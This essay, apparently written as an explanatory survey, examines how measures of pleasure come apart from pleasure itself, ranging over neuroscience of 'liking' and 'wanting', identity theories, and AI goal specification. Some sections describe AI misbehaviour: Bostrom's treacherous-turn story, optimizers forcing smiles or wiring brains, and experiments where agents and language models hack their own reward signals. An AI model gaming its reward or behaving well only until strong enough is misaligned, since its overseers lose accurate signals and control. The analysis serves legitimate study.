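# Pleasure Markers Without Pleasure, and Pleasure Without Its Proper Object

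## Two ways of satisfying a measure of pleasure

Pleasure, in the broad sense used by philosophers and psychologists, includes every way of feeling good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) lists joy, gladness, liking and enjoyment, and also includes the quiet cheerfulness of a good mood. Nobody can observe another person's pleasure directly, so a doctor, pollster or engineer who wants to know whether people are pleased has to rely on signs such as a smile, an answer on a questionnaire, a chemical in the blood or activity on a brain scan. These signs usually work well enough, but they work less well once somebody tries to produce as much of the sign as possible, because the easiest way to do so may bypass whatever made the sign worth measuring.

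Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, gives two examples that writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have repeated ever since. In the first, programmers give a machine the goal "Make us smile", expecting something like jokes, and the machine paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent smile. In the second, the goal is "Make us happy", and the machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

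Bostrom calls both cases "perverse instantiation", meaning that a machine satisfies its goal as written while violating what the programmers intended. The label fits both, but it obscures the difference between them. The people with paralysed faces may be terrified even though they are smiling. If the electrodes work as Bostrom supposes, the people who have them feel real and intense pleasure, but nothing has happened in their lives for them to be pleased about.

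Appealing to intentions does not help to separate the cases. Wolf-Brenner argues in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* that the notion of intention is too vague to identify what goes wrong even in one of the cases. The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, never intended its 37th move in the second game, yet nobody thinks the move was perverse. People use such systems because they find solutions that nobody had in mind.

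The more useful question is where the machine intervened. Katja Grace's summary of the passage for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 12* (2014), lays out the steps. Things in the world make people happy, and their happiness makes them smile. A machine whose goal is smiles can start at the beginning and improve the world. It can also make people happy directly, without improving the world, or move their facial muscles without making them happy.

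Tightening the goal makes the machine intervene further back along this chain. John Danaher's commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies follows Bostrom through the repairs. If the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, the machine stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles, and everyone smiles with no more pleasure than before. If the programmers then ask for happiness itself instead of smiles, the machine produces it with an electrode. The happiness is now real, but the programmers still don't have what they wanted.

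### Marker, pleasure and proper object

A *marker* is anything people can observe or record and use as a sign of pleasure. *Pleasure* is the good feeling that the marker is supposed to indicate. The *proper object* of a pleasure is what it is about, or what it responds to, when things go right, such as a friend's company, a finished piece of work, or a cold drink on a hot day.

The words "or what it responds to" are needed because plenty of ordinary pleasure does not seem to be about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a pleasant nap and a diffuse good mood, and neither is plausibly a malfunction. But a good mood on a Saturday morning may still respond to something, such as a night's sleep or the end of a hard week. Pleasure produced by an electrode responds to the current and would be the same whatever else was happening.

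With these terms the possible combinations look like this:

| Combination | Marker | Pleasure | Proper object | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The measure works | Yes | Yes | Yes | A woman smiles on meeting an old friend at the station |
| Marker without experience | Yes | No | Does not arise | A shop assistant smiles at the fortieth customer of the day |
| Experience without its proper object | Yes | Yes | No | A man three drinks in beams his way through a dull party |
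| Missed pleasure | No | Yes | Either | A reader deep in a novel sits there stony-faced |

Bostrom's smile example is a case of *marker without experience*. The same failure can occur without a machine or a face, as when a guest praises overcooked fish without enjoying it. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), the psychologist Kent Berridge makes this point against colleagues who treat verbal reports as the best evidence of emotion. He notes that a computer program could talk compellingly about enjoying a sunset, but this would not prove that it enjoyed anything.

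*Experience without its proper object* describes the electrode case and, in a milder form, the man at the party. He is enjoying himself, but if somebody asks him why, he will probably credit the company by mistake. Psychologists can produce this kind of mistake on purpose. In experiments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, people were shown a photograph of a smiling face in a way that kept them from noticing it, then tried a drink and came to like it better. The usual explanation is that an unconscious process attributes the good feeling to whatever prominent thing comes next. If that is right, the brain has to construct the link between a pleasure and its object, and can get it wrong.

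Missed pleasure gets less attention than the other two, perhaps because it is less interesting. The reader with the novel may not report the pleasure if somebody interrupts to ask. Some evidence suggests that demanding tasks reduce the brain activity people use to keep track of how they feel, and that trying to observe a pleasure can do the same. An *optimizer* is an agent, human or machine, that searches for the easiest way to raise a given measure, so it gains nothing from pleasure that the marker misses. If a holiday camp rates its evenings by the volume of laughter, it will eventually replace the library with a comedian, and the ratings will not show the readers' loss.

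### Why it matters which failure has occurred

When an optimizer produces a paralysed smile, the result resembles something valuable but is worthless on any theory of value. The smile involves no pleasure, so it has no value if only pleasure is good in itself. Hardly anyone wants such a smile, so it doesn't help if a good life consists in getting what one wants. Nor does any sensible list of the good things in life include a facial expression.

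One of Bostrom's stories shows why electrode pleasure is harder to judge. In a passage of the book reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the final goal of making its project's sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can only do this in ordinary ways, by giving helpful answers, having a delightful personality and making money. The sponsor grows more satisfied as the AI becomes more capable, and everyone concludes that the project is going well. Then the AI works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve its goal more fully and reliably. Bostrom uses the story to illustrate a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well until it is strong enough to do something else.

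The AI pursues the same goal throughout this story and succeeds throughout. The sponsor is happy at the start and happier at the end, but the happiness first depends on good answers and a growing bank balance, and later on a wire. Bostrom remarks that the sponsor might not have wanted to become "a grinning idiot". Most readers will agree, but the phrase is a verdict without an argument. A hedonist, who holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, could reply that the sponsor has never been better off and that only the lack of consent is objectionable. Aristotle would have disagreed. He held that pleasure accompanies activities done well, so it normally reflects how well a life is going, which pleasure from a wire does not. The same disagreement underlies the argument over the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user any experiences they liked.

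The two failures also need different fixes. Better measurement can reduce the number of empty markers. For example, an investigator who suspects the shop assistant's smile can ask the assistant's friends, or look for signs that are harder to fake. But better measurement won't rule out the electrode, because even a perfect pleasure meter would correctly show that the wired sponsor felt excellent. Anyone who objects to that outcome has to reject pleasure as the target or add a condition about where the pleasure comes from.

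Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, thinks all these scenarios are incoherent, including the one Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over, in which a machine mistakes tiny smiley faces for happy people. He thinks an AI too intelligent for anyone to stop would not also believe that benevolence means doing something violent to people against their will. Bostrom answers that "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," but that it has no goal of doing what its programmers meant. This is a good answer if designers write a machine's goal down once and leave it fixed, but Loosemore denies that they have to build machines that way. Bostrom's worry about definitions is harder to answer. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, quotes Bostrom as pointing out that no programming language has a built-in term for happiness, so a programmer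 who wants to write the goal into the code has to define happiness in other terms.

The distinction between the two failures does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. A restaurant manager who docks waiters' pay for not smiling gets smiles without pleasure. A distiller sells pleasure that people can feel without having anything to be pleased about.

### 'Liking' and 'wanting'

Bostrom's story assumes that an electrode in the right place would delight the sponsor. Many neuroscientists once thought so too. Their doubts come from a distinction between two effects of reward on the brain, which Berridge calls 'liking' and 'wanting', using quotation marks to set them apart from the ordinary words. 'Liking' is the brain's hedonic reaction to a reward, such as the immediate response to sugar on the tongue. Researchers infer it from behaviour, and they count it whether or not the person or animal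 consciously feels anything. 'Wanting' is a motivational pull that makes a reward, or a cue for it, grab attention and attract the person or animal. It depends heavily on the brain chemical dopamine. It differs from wanting in the ordinary sense, since people can want to see the dentist for good reasons without feeling any such pull.

Until the late 1980s, Berridge and his colleagues assumed that 'liking' and 'wanting' were two names for one process, and that dopamine produced it. When they removed nearly all the dopamine from the brains of rats, the rats no longer 'wanted' to eat, but their facial reactions to a sweet taste stayed the same. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. When the researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats ate eagerly but showed no extra signs of 'liking' the food. In later studies of people, drugs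 that block dopamine receptors reduced how much people said they wanted more of a food or a drug, but didn't change how much they said they liked it.

So a measure of 'wanting' cannot replace a measure of 'liking', or vice versa. Judging people's pleasure by what they pursue will overstate it whenever 'wanting' exceeds 'liking', as it can in addiction. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), by Terry Robinson and Berridge, notes that if dopamine were pleasure, an addict with an oversensitive dopamine system should enjoy the drug more and get by on less of it, which is not what happens in addiction. Similarly, 15 per cent or more of the Parkinson's patients who take certain newer drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors begin to gamble, shop or pursue sex compulsively, but do not seem to enjoy these things any more than they used to. Judging by pursuit would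 understate the pleasure of many patients with schizophrenia, who rate ice cream as highly as anyone does while eating it but make little effort to get any.

Edmund Rolls does not accept that 'wanting' and 'liking' are so separate. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that when genes or learning make something a reward, this explains both the work an animal does to get it and the emotion the animal has on receiving it. This would be an efficient way for motivation and emotion to evolve. It is a good explanation of why 'wanting' and 'liking' usually go together, but a weaker one of why they occur separately in Berridge's rats.

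If Berridge is right, Bostrom's electrodes may not cause much pleasure. The classic reward electrodes made rats and human patients work eagerly for more stimulation, and observers took the eagerness for pleasure. Berridge suspects that the electrodes produced a great deal of 'wanting' and perhaps not much 'liking'. A sponsor with such an electrode might press the button all day and enjoy very little of it. The button-pressing would then be a marker without the experience, which is the same failure as the paralysed smile. The psychologist Gary Marcus's version, which Loosemore quotes, has the same weakness, because its machine tries to maximise human pleasure with "an intravenous dopamine drip". Bostrom's example still works, but only if one stipulates that the electrode causes real pleasure.

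### What the word 'pleasure' might pick out

Researchers count a reaction as 'liking' whether or not anyone feels it, so 'liking' is not by definition pleasure. Whether an unfelt reaction in the brain could be a pleasure depends on what pleasure is, and so does which row of the table some of the stranger cases belong in. Identity theorists hold that pleasure is identical to a certain type of brain state. Role theorists, whom philosophers usually call functionalists, hold that a state is pleasure because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. On the feeling view, a version of which John Locke held, pleasure is a felt quality of experience. Defenders of the attitude view, such as Fred Feldman, take pleasure to be a favourable attitude, or in some versions a desire, directed at something. On the representational view, pleasure represents something as good or beneficial, so a pleasure,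 like a belief, can be mistaken.

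## Which error each kind of marker invites

Whichever of these views is right, pleasure has causes and effects, and a marker can fall anywhere among them. Its position largely determines how someone could raise it with little effort, and therefore which of the two failures to expect.

### Effects, correlates and causes

Most everyday markers, such as smiles, laughter and compliments to the cook, are effects of pleasure. An effect is good evidence of pleasure as long as pleasure is what usually causes it. In a smile, the brain areas that control the face send a signal through the facial nerve, which makes certain muscles contract. Those areas become active when a person is pleased, but also when the person poses for a photograph. An optimizer can trigger any of these stages directly, as Bostrom's machine does, without the earlier ones, and so produce the marker without the experience.

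Reports are effects too, and they are easier to influence than facial expressions. A hotel that offers a free drink for a five-star review will get five-star reviews. Reports can also mislead without such an incentive. The psychiatrist Robert Heath, who implanted electrodes in the brains of dozens of patients, wrote that they usually described the stimulation by saying "I feel good" and little more. Berridge (2003), in *Pleasures of the brain*, points out that a patient who felt only 'wanting' might well say the same.

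Some effects of pleasure also have other causes. Rats chirp at about 50 kilohertz when they play or when a researcher tickles them, and the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp interpreted these chirps as something like laughter. Berridge notes that rats also make them when one rat invades another's territory. A laboratory that tried to maximise chirping might therefore increase either pleasure or fighting.

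A correlate of pleasure here means something that shares a cause with pleasure but neither causes it nor results from it. People wearing sunglasses on a beach tend to be in a good mood because sunshine leads to both, but handing out sunglasses in the rain wouldn't improve anyone's mood. Many brain-scan patterns may be like this. When a pleasant taste activates a brain area, the activity may help cause the pleasure, result from it, or be a separate effect of the taste. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, responds to pleasant tastes, touch, music and winning money, but in monkeys it also responds to a cue that food is coming. If restaurants were rated by this activity, a restaurant could raise its rating by improving its menu, which acts as a cue for food, while neglecting the food itself.

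Whether raising a correlate also raises pleasure depends on the method. Better food strengthens the whole shared cause, so it raises pleasure too. An optimizer raises only the correlate if it finds the part of the cause that drives the correlate alone, or if it stimulates the brain area directly.

Markers that are causes of pleasure invite a different error. Suppose the marker is activity at opioid receptors, the molecules through which morphine acts, in a part of the brain where that activity increases 'liking'. A dose of morphine activates the receptors, which changes the firing of the neurons that carry them. This affects the next structure in the pathway, and eventually the person enjoys something more. An optimizer can't raise this marker by changing a facial expression, because the expression comes later in the sequence. But the receptors respond to the drug much as they respond to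 the brain's own opioids, whatever prompted the brain to release them. A friend's company, a good dinner and an injection can all raise the marker, and the injection is probably the easiest to supply, so the usual result of optimizing for it is pleasure without its proper object.

Even a cause of pleasure can increase without any pleasure if a later step in producing it fails. In rats, opioids acting in the nucleus accumbens, a structure beneath the cortex at the front of the brain, increase 'liking'. Neurons there send many of their signals to the neighbouring ventral pallidum, and damage to the ventral pallidum abolishes the rats' positive reactions to sugar. *Activation of posterior ventral pallidum by bitter taste in mice* cites the same result for drugs that only silence the ventral pallidum's neurons. An animal with that damage could presumably have plenty of receptor activity in the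 accumbens but no 'liking'. If an identity theory is true, pleasure is a brain state, and a marker consisting of that state could never occur without pleasure, though the pleasure could still lack a proper object.

However far upstream the marker is, an optimizer is normally rewarded according to a recorded number. That record is an effect of what it records, so editing the file can raise the score without changing the brain.

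### An invented example with prices

The following figures are invented. A cruise company has £1,000 to spend on one passenger, and a camera scores how much the passenger smiles. Each point of pleasure adds one point to the smile score. Good food, music and company produce pleasure at £10 a point. A small device on the cheeks contracts the smiling muscles at £2 a point and has no effect on how the passenger feels. If the company spends *x* pounds on the good things and the rest on the device, then

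smile score = *x*/10 + (1,000 − *x*)/2 = 500 − 0.4*x*.

Each pound spent on food or music instead of the device lowers the score by 0.4 of a point, so a maximizer sets *x* to zero. The company buys 500 points of smiling and no pleasure for the passenger. Without the device, the same money would have bought 100 points of smiling and 100 of pleasure. Even if the device cost £9.90 a point, the company would still spend the whole budget on it to gain one extra point of smiling.

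Now the company replaces the camera with a meter that measures activity at the passenger's opioid receptors, which makes the cheek device useless. The food and music still cost £10 a point, but a drug raises the reading for £4 a point, so the company spends everything on the drug and gets 250 points. This brings 250 points of real pleasure, more than the food and music could have provided, if the rest of the passenger's brain is working normally, but none if the next link has failed.

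| What the company pays for | What it buys | Marker | Pleasure | Pleasure with a proper object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, no device available | Food, music, company | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Smiles, device available | The device | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Receptor activity, drug available | The drug | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| Receptor activity, next link failed | The drug | 250 | 0 | 0 |

Constant prices make the company's choice starker than usual. In real life, the first pleasures are cheap and later ones cost more. Suppose the first point of pleasure costs 10p, the second 20p, and so on, while the company again pays for smiles and the device again costs £2 a point. The company buys the good things until the next point would cost more than £2. It gets 20 points this way for £21, and another 489 from the device with the remaining £979. Without the device, it would have bought 140 points of pleasure.

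With a budget of £21, however, the company would have spent every penny on things the passenger enjoyed. Anyone who ran a trial on that scale would see smiles and pleasure rise together, point for point, and might reasonably conclude that smiles were safe to pay for. Bostrom's AI also pleased its sponsor by ordinary means while it was weak, but the cruise company shows that a bigger budget alone can cause the change, without any deceit.

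### What a rat's face is evidence of

Neuroscientists who study 'liking' in animals also have to rely on an effect, and they have worked out fairly carefully what can be inferred from it. Their main instrument is the taste reactivity test. The review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* traces it to Jacob Steiner, who described newborn babies' facial reactions to different tastes in the early 1970s. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren then adapted it for rats. Grill (2014), in *Ingestive Classics*, recalls that they wanted to explain why various treatments made rodents eat less. A rat that leaves its food may dislike the taste, or it may never have gone over to try it. Grill and Norgren put the taste directly into the rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat did not have to approach the food.

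Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, used a current version of the method. They ran a millilitre of sugar solution into each rat's mouth over one minute and filmed its face from below with a mirror. They then went through the video frame by frame, counting rhythmic tongue movements and paw licking as 'liking', and gaping, head shaking and chin rubbing as 'disgust'. The solution was only 1 per cent sugar, to leave room for the reactions to increase.

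Berridge argues that the reactions depend on how good a taste is, and are not simple reflexes to particular chemicals such as sugar. An observer can tell from a baby's face whether the baby likes a taste, but not which taste it is. Mild salt can produce the same face as mild sugar, and very sour, very salty and bitter tastes all produce similar grimaces. Chimpanzees and orangutans react much as human babies do, and sometimes raise the corners of their mouths at something sweet. Monkeys share fewer of the expressions, and rats fewer still, but the timing of the movements scales with body size in the same way in all these species, which suggests a common evolutionary origin.

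A drug that increases the reactions might, like the cheek device, be driving the muscles directly. Murata and Berridge were able to check this when they injected one of three drugs into the inner part of the olfactory tubercle, a region low in the front of the brain. 'Liking' reactions to sugar rose to between 173 and 198 per cent of their normal level. But the rats did not make these faces between the injection and the sugar, so the drugs increased the reactions only when there was something in the mouth to like. None of the drugs increased the reactions when the researchers injected them a millimetre or two further out, and the opioid one reduced them to 61 per cent. Researchers call a small site where drugs or light can increase 'liking' reactions a *hedonic hotspot*.

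If these reactions reflect pleasure, the rats do not fit neatly into any row of the table in the previous section. Sugar is a proper object for a rat's pleasure, but sugar alone accounts for only a little over half of the reactions, and the drug accounts for the rest. Something similar happens when a person smokes cannabis and then thinks a cheese sandwich is the best they have ever eaten.

### Faces without forebrains, and awareness without a face

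The test's oddest results come from decerebrate rats, in which a surgeon has cut the connection between the brainstem and everything in front of it. Grill and Norgren, in *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, found that these rats accept and reject tastes with the same movements as intact rats. When hungry, they swallowed a taste that they had rejected when full. They did not show bait shyness, an ordinary rat's habit of avoiding a taste that once made it ill. In *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, Grill and Norgren describe such rats as immobile, with no spontaneous activity except grooming.

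A few human infants are born without a forebrain. In *Can they Feel?*, a paper on patients with severe brain injuries, Graham (2018) cites evidence from such infants and from animals that the brainstem alone can produce rudimentary reactions to pleasant things.

Many people who think conscious pleasure requires a cortex will regard decerebrate rats' positive reactions to sweet tastes as a marker without experience, produced without any optimizer. Berridge is more cautious. A benzodiazepine, a drug in the same family as Valium, increases these reactions in decerebrate rats, as it does in intact ones. That would be surprising if the reactions were simple reflexes, and Berridge infers that the brainstem contains a remnant of the 'liking' process. Whether or not such a remnant counts as pleasure, an optimizer that counted licks would have no reason to preserve the parts of the rat that licking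 doesn't require.

Although the brainstem can produce licking on its own, the forebrain probably helps control it in an intact rat. Howard Cromwell, working in Berridge's laboratory, destroyed neurons in the ventral pallidum, and for weeks the rats reacted to sugar as though it were bitter. Losing this small part of the forebrain therefore abolishes the licking, even though losing the whole forebrain does not. Similarly, Grill and Norgren found that rats made only rejection movements if they had kept the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, but lost the structures in front of it. The most likely explanation is that the forebrain normally controls the brainstem's reactions and that a damaged forebrain pushes them towards disgust. If so, licking is evidence about the forebrain in an intact rat but not in a decerebrate one.

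Some human patients have the reverse problem. People with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, or the vegetative state, open their eyes and seem to sleep and wake, but show no sign of awareness. Researchers have asked such patients, while scanning their brains, to imagine playing tennis or finding their way around their home for 30 seconds, then to relax. Graham reports that in 17 to 19 per cent of the patients, the relevant brain areas became active on request and quiet again afterwards. Some patients could even answer yes-or-no questions this way, such as whether they were in a grocery store. The patients who responded are conscious and understand speech, but nobody could tell by watching them.

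When Graham wrote, nobody had studied whether these patients could feel pleasure. Graham thinks they probably can, partly because the ventral pallidum and the nucleus accumbens seem to help keep people awake, so a patient who is awake may also have kept the machinery for 'liking'. Graham admits this is only suggestive, and many of the patients have extensive damage to the cortex.

Research on pain gives a closer comparison. In one study that Graham describes, researchers gave strong electric shocks to a nerve in the arms of 15 unresponsive patients. The shocks activated the first sensory area of the cortex in every patient but nothing beyond it, so the patients probably felt no pain. In a later study of five patients who showed occasional signs of awareness, similar stimulation activated a wider network, including an area associated with the unpleasantness of pain. If awareness and wider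 activation also go together in pleasure, patients with hidden awareness can probably enjoy a favourite song.

If a hospital rated its care by smiles, spending money on the pleasure of patients who don't smile would not raise its score. A hospital trying to maximize that score would spend the money on other patients. Graham recommends providing music, television and company anyway, because they cost little and, even if the patients feel no pleasure, unfelt 'liking' might improve their mood or make pain easier to bear.

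### Smiles and molecular smiley faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to build machines that would care about people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness penalised them.

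Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, criticised the proposal in a draft book chapter in 2006. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent machine with such values would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". The chapter also told a story about the US Army, which Yudkowsky admits in a later essay, *Magical Categories*, may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It sorted a hundred new photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon tried it on its own photographs, it did no better than chance. All the researchers' tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds, which were not correlated with tanks outside that batch.

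Hibbard (2006) objected to the comparison. *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several public mailing lists, argues that a superintelligent machine would recognise human expressions more accurately than people do, so a smiley face would not fool it. Hibbard had also replaced the design by then. In a 2004 version, one part of the machine would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, rewarded by people's agreement. Another part would learn how to act, rewarded by the happiness that the first part recognised.

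Yudkowsky (2006), replying under the same heading, accepted that the machine could tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but the machine could still class both as smiles. If the training examples include three smiles marked "plus" and some dogs, cats and boats marked "minus", one rule that fits them counts molecular smiley faces as smiles, and another does not. Nothing in the examples favours the second rule, although every human would choose it. The number of possible rules is enormous. By the later essay's calculation, a black-and-white picture 256 pixels square has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2 to the power of 65,536 possible pictures, and 2 to the power of *that* number of ways to divide them into two groups. More computing power does not help, because the pictures do not contain the information about which division people want. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 design had the same fault,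 since a machine seeking agreement could make tiny loudspeakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

In his last email of the exchange (2006), Hibbard replied that people understand each other because they agree on most classifications. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with humans' classifications will learn to classify as they do, and nearly all humans agree that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He thought it contradictory to imagine a machine that was clever enough to rule the world but could not tell the difference.

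Hibbard's answer handles recognition well. A machine that keeps learning from people can ask about a new borderline case when it comes up, and today's AI models can explain why a smiley face is not a happy person. But better recognition cannot fix a weakness in the 2004 design, which replaced smiles with people's agreement. Agreement is an effect of what people think, just as a smile is an effect of what they feel, and an optimizer can get it with flattery, bribery or a loudspeaker.

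Yudkowsky's essay also raises an objection that applies even if the machine recognises smiles perfectly. Suppose it classes as smiles exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would. Once it is powerful enough, it still wires its programmers' faces into permanent smiles and starts making copies. These are all real smiles by Hibbard's standard, but the machine's goal does not include the feelings behind them.

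A parent who gives a baby its first spoonful of mashed carrot wants the baby to like it, and watches the baby's face for signs of that. Pushing up the corners of the baby's mouth would ruin the evidence without making the baby like carrot. Similarly, a machine that used smiles only as evidence of pleasure would have no reason to force one, because forcing a smile would make it useless as evidence. Hibbard could fairly say that his proposal was always about happiness, not smiles. But training on expressions may not teach a machine the difference. If the happy people in the examples are always the ones who look happy, a machine that values the look will do as well in training as one that values the happiness. Even a machine that did learn to value the pleasure behind the smile would still have to choose between the dinner at £10 a point and the drug at £4.

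Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about machines that nobody could build, but researchers have since given small learning agents an internal signal of success and a way to tamper with it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. Each agent had three numerical "needs" that grew over time, and it earned reward by relieving them through exploring, picking up the key and opening the door. The agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when Metoyer added an action that reset all the needs to zero. They failed even though finishing the task earned more than 0.75 points on every layout Metoyer checked, and relief could never earn more than that per attempt. This may be because behaving almost at random already kept their needs low. When Metoyer deducted 0.1 points for each reset, the agents learned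 the task in all 20 runs. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, rewarded two small language models with the grades that the models gave their own work. When one of them had to summarise news articles, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of about 0.20 when an outside score set the reward. So an easy way to get a signal can displace what the signal was for in real learners as well as in invented examples. But neither experiment is evidence about pleasure, because the needs and grades are numbers, and neither paper gives any reason to think that changing them feels like anything.

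## The view that pleasure is a brain state

According to the identity theory, some of the activity in a person's brain is that person's pleasure. If so, a surgeon who produces that activity also produces the pleasure. A programmer, by contrast, can reset a need or inflate a grade in a learning agent without making anything feel better.

### Sensations as brain processes

U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart, colleagues at the University of Adelaide in the 1950s, gave the theory its modern form. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Place proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain, just as lightning is a motion of electric charges. He did not mean that the words "consciousness" and "brain process" have the same meaning. People talked about lightning for thousands of years before anyone knew about electric charge, and people who know nothing about neurons can talk about their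 headaches.

In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), Smart made clear that he meant sensations are strictly identical to brain processes, not separate things that brain processes cause or always accompany. Philosophers now usually explain the idea with water, which is H2O and not something H2O causes. Water made by burning hydrogen in oxygen is as real as rainwater, whatever the chemist's reasons for making it.

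Identity is hard to tell from a very close connection. Place noted that the tides follow the moon, but nobody thinks that the tides are the moon. He suggested that scientists and ordinary observers are observing the same thing when the scientific account directly explains what the observers notice. Lightning is an electric discharge, for example, because the discharge explains the flash in the sky. Smart admitted that no experiment could decide between his theory and the view that sensations are a by-product of brain processes, with no effects of their own. He preferred identity because it was simpler. He compared the rival view to the idea that the universe began in 4004 BC complete with fossils, which no experiment can rule out either.

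Smart wrote mainly about after-images and aches. Extending the theory to pleasure assumes that a pleasure is an event, like an ache. Gilbert Ryle, who influenced both men, denied this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, Ryle thought that doing something with pleasure is just doing it wholeheartedly, without distraction. On that view, a gardener's enjoyment is a way of gardening, and there is no separate event that could be a brain process. But the effects of illness and medicine suggest that pleasure is something more specific. According to the same entry, depression suppresses pleasure in general, and antidepressants can restore it. By contrast, no illness removes all of a person's beliefs and nothing else, and no drug restores beliefs.

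An identity theorist can make a claim about individual events or about kinds of event. *Token identity* means that each episode of pleasure is a brain event. Donald Davidson defended a theory like this in *Mental Events* (1970), while denying that strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of physical event. *Type identity* is the stronger claim that pleasure, as a kind, is one kind of brain event, so every episode of pleasure is an event of that kind.

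Only type identity is useful to an optimizer. Suppose Ana's enjoyment of a peach on Tuesday is a particular burst of firing in her brain. Token identity does not imply that a similar burst on Wednesday, or in someone else's brain, would also be enjoyment. Similarly, every wedding consists of movements and sounds, but two actors who repeat them on a stage do not get married. If type identity is true, any burst of the right kind is a pleasure. N will stand for that kind of brain state.

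### Finding N through its role

Place and Smart left it to neuroscientists to find out which brain processes are which sensations. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) describes a method, which philosophers call natural kindism, for such a search. A natural kind is a category, such as gold or water, whose members share a nature that scientists can investigate.

The search begins with what people already believe about the typical causes and effects of a mental state. Paul Griffiths, who developed the method for emotions, began with the typical effects of anger, such as a racing heart, a rush of adrenaline and a characteristic facial expression. He argued that a single built-in program in the brains of humans and other mammals produces all these effects, and concluded that basic anger is a state of that program. Someone searching for pleasure would begin with its typical causes,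 such as good food and good company, and its typical effects, such as smiles, compliments and a wish to carry on. They would then look for a brain state that comes between these causes and effects.

There may be no brain state that is pleasure, or there may be more than one. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Griffiths thinks that emotion in general is also at least two kinds of thing, and that scientists should stop using a word when it turns out to cover more than one kind.

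Philosophers also disagree about whether a mental state's role defines it or only helps people find it. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder take roughly the second view of desire. They think its typical effects help people identify it but need not be part of what it is, much as a burglar identified by footprints would be the same person without having left them. Pober prefers to define a mental state by its role, as the typical, though not invariable, cause of certain effects.

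The difference matters for a patient whose N has lost its connections to the face, to speech and to choice. If the role was only a clue, as in the detective's approach, then N is pleasure wherever it occurs, and the patient still feels pleasure, although nobody could find this out by watching or asking. This is the identity theory in its purest form. If the role is part of what pleasure is, the case is much less clear, and the theory is closer to the role theory.

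### Morillo's reward events

Carolyn Morillo, a philosopher at the University of New Orleans, applied this kind of reasoning to pleasure in two articles and a book between 1990 and 1995. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sets out her argument. Desires explain actions, so a desire cannot simply be a tendency to act, or the explanation would be trivial. Neuroscience suggests that releases of dopamine in the brain's reward system, together with beliefs, start actions. Morillo argued that these releases are also episodes of pleasure. If so, episodes of pleasure play the role in starting actions that people attribute to desires, and she concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure.

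Commentators differ over how strong an identity claim this is. The encyclopedia entry first describes the pleasures as identical to the neural events, but later calls the reward system the "neural realization" of pleasure. The second phrase is weaker, because many philosophers think a state can be distinct from what realizes it, as a statue may be distinct from its bronze. The publisher's summary of Morillo's 1995 book, *Contingent Creatures*, describes pleasure as a "distinct, separable, noncognitive quality of experience". Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, likewise groups her with philosophers who take pleasure to be a felt part of experience that is attractive in itself.

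These descriptions are compatible. Smart never denied that an ache feels like something, only that the feeling is anything besides a brain process. Morillo most plausibly held a feeling view of pleasure and added a claim about which brain event that feeling is. One could accept the first without the second. She also held that, morality aside, pleasure is the only thing good in itself, which could be true even if she picked the wrong brain event.

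Morillo probably mistook a cause of pleasure for pleasure itself. Schroeder agrees with her that the reward system is a common cause of action and pleasure, but thinks that its output is a form of unconscious learning and that pleasure is one of its effects. Morillo's evidence was that the reward system is active when people feel pleasure, and that drugs and electrodes that stimulate it cause pleasure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we would expect the same evidence if the system were only a normal cause of pleasure. The evidence shows that the two go together, as the moon and the tides do, but not that they are the same thing.

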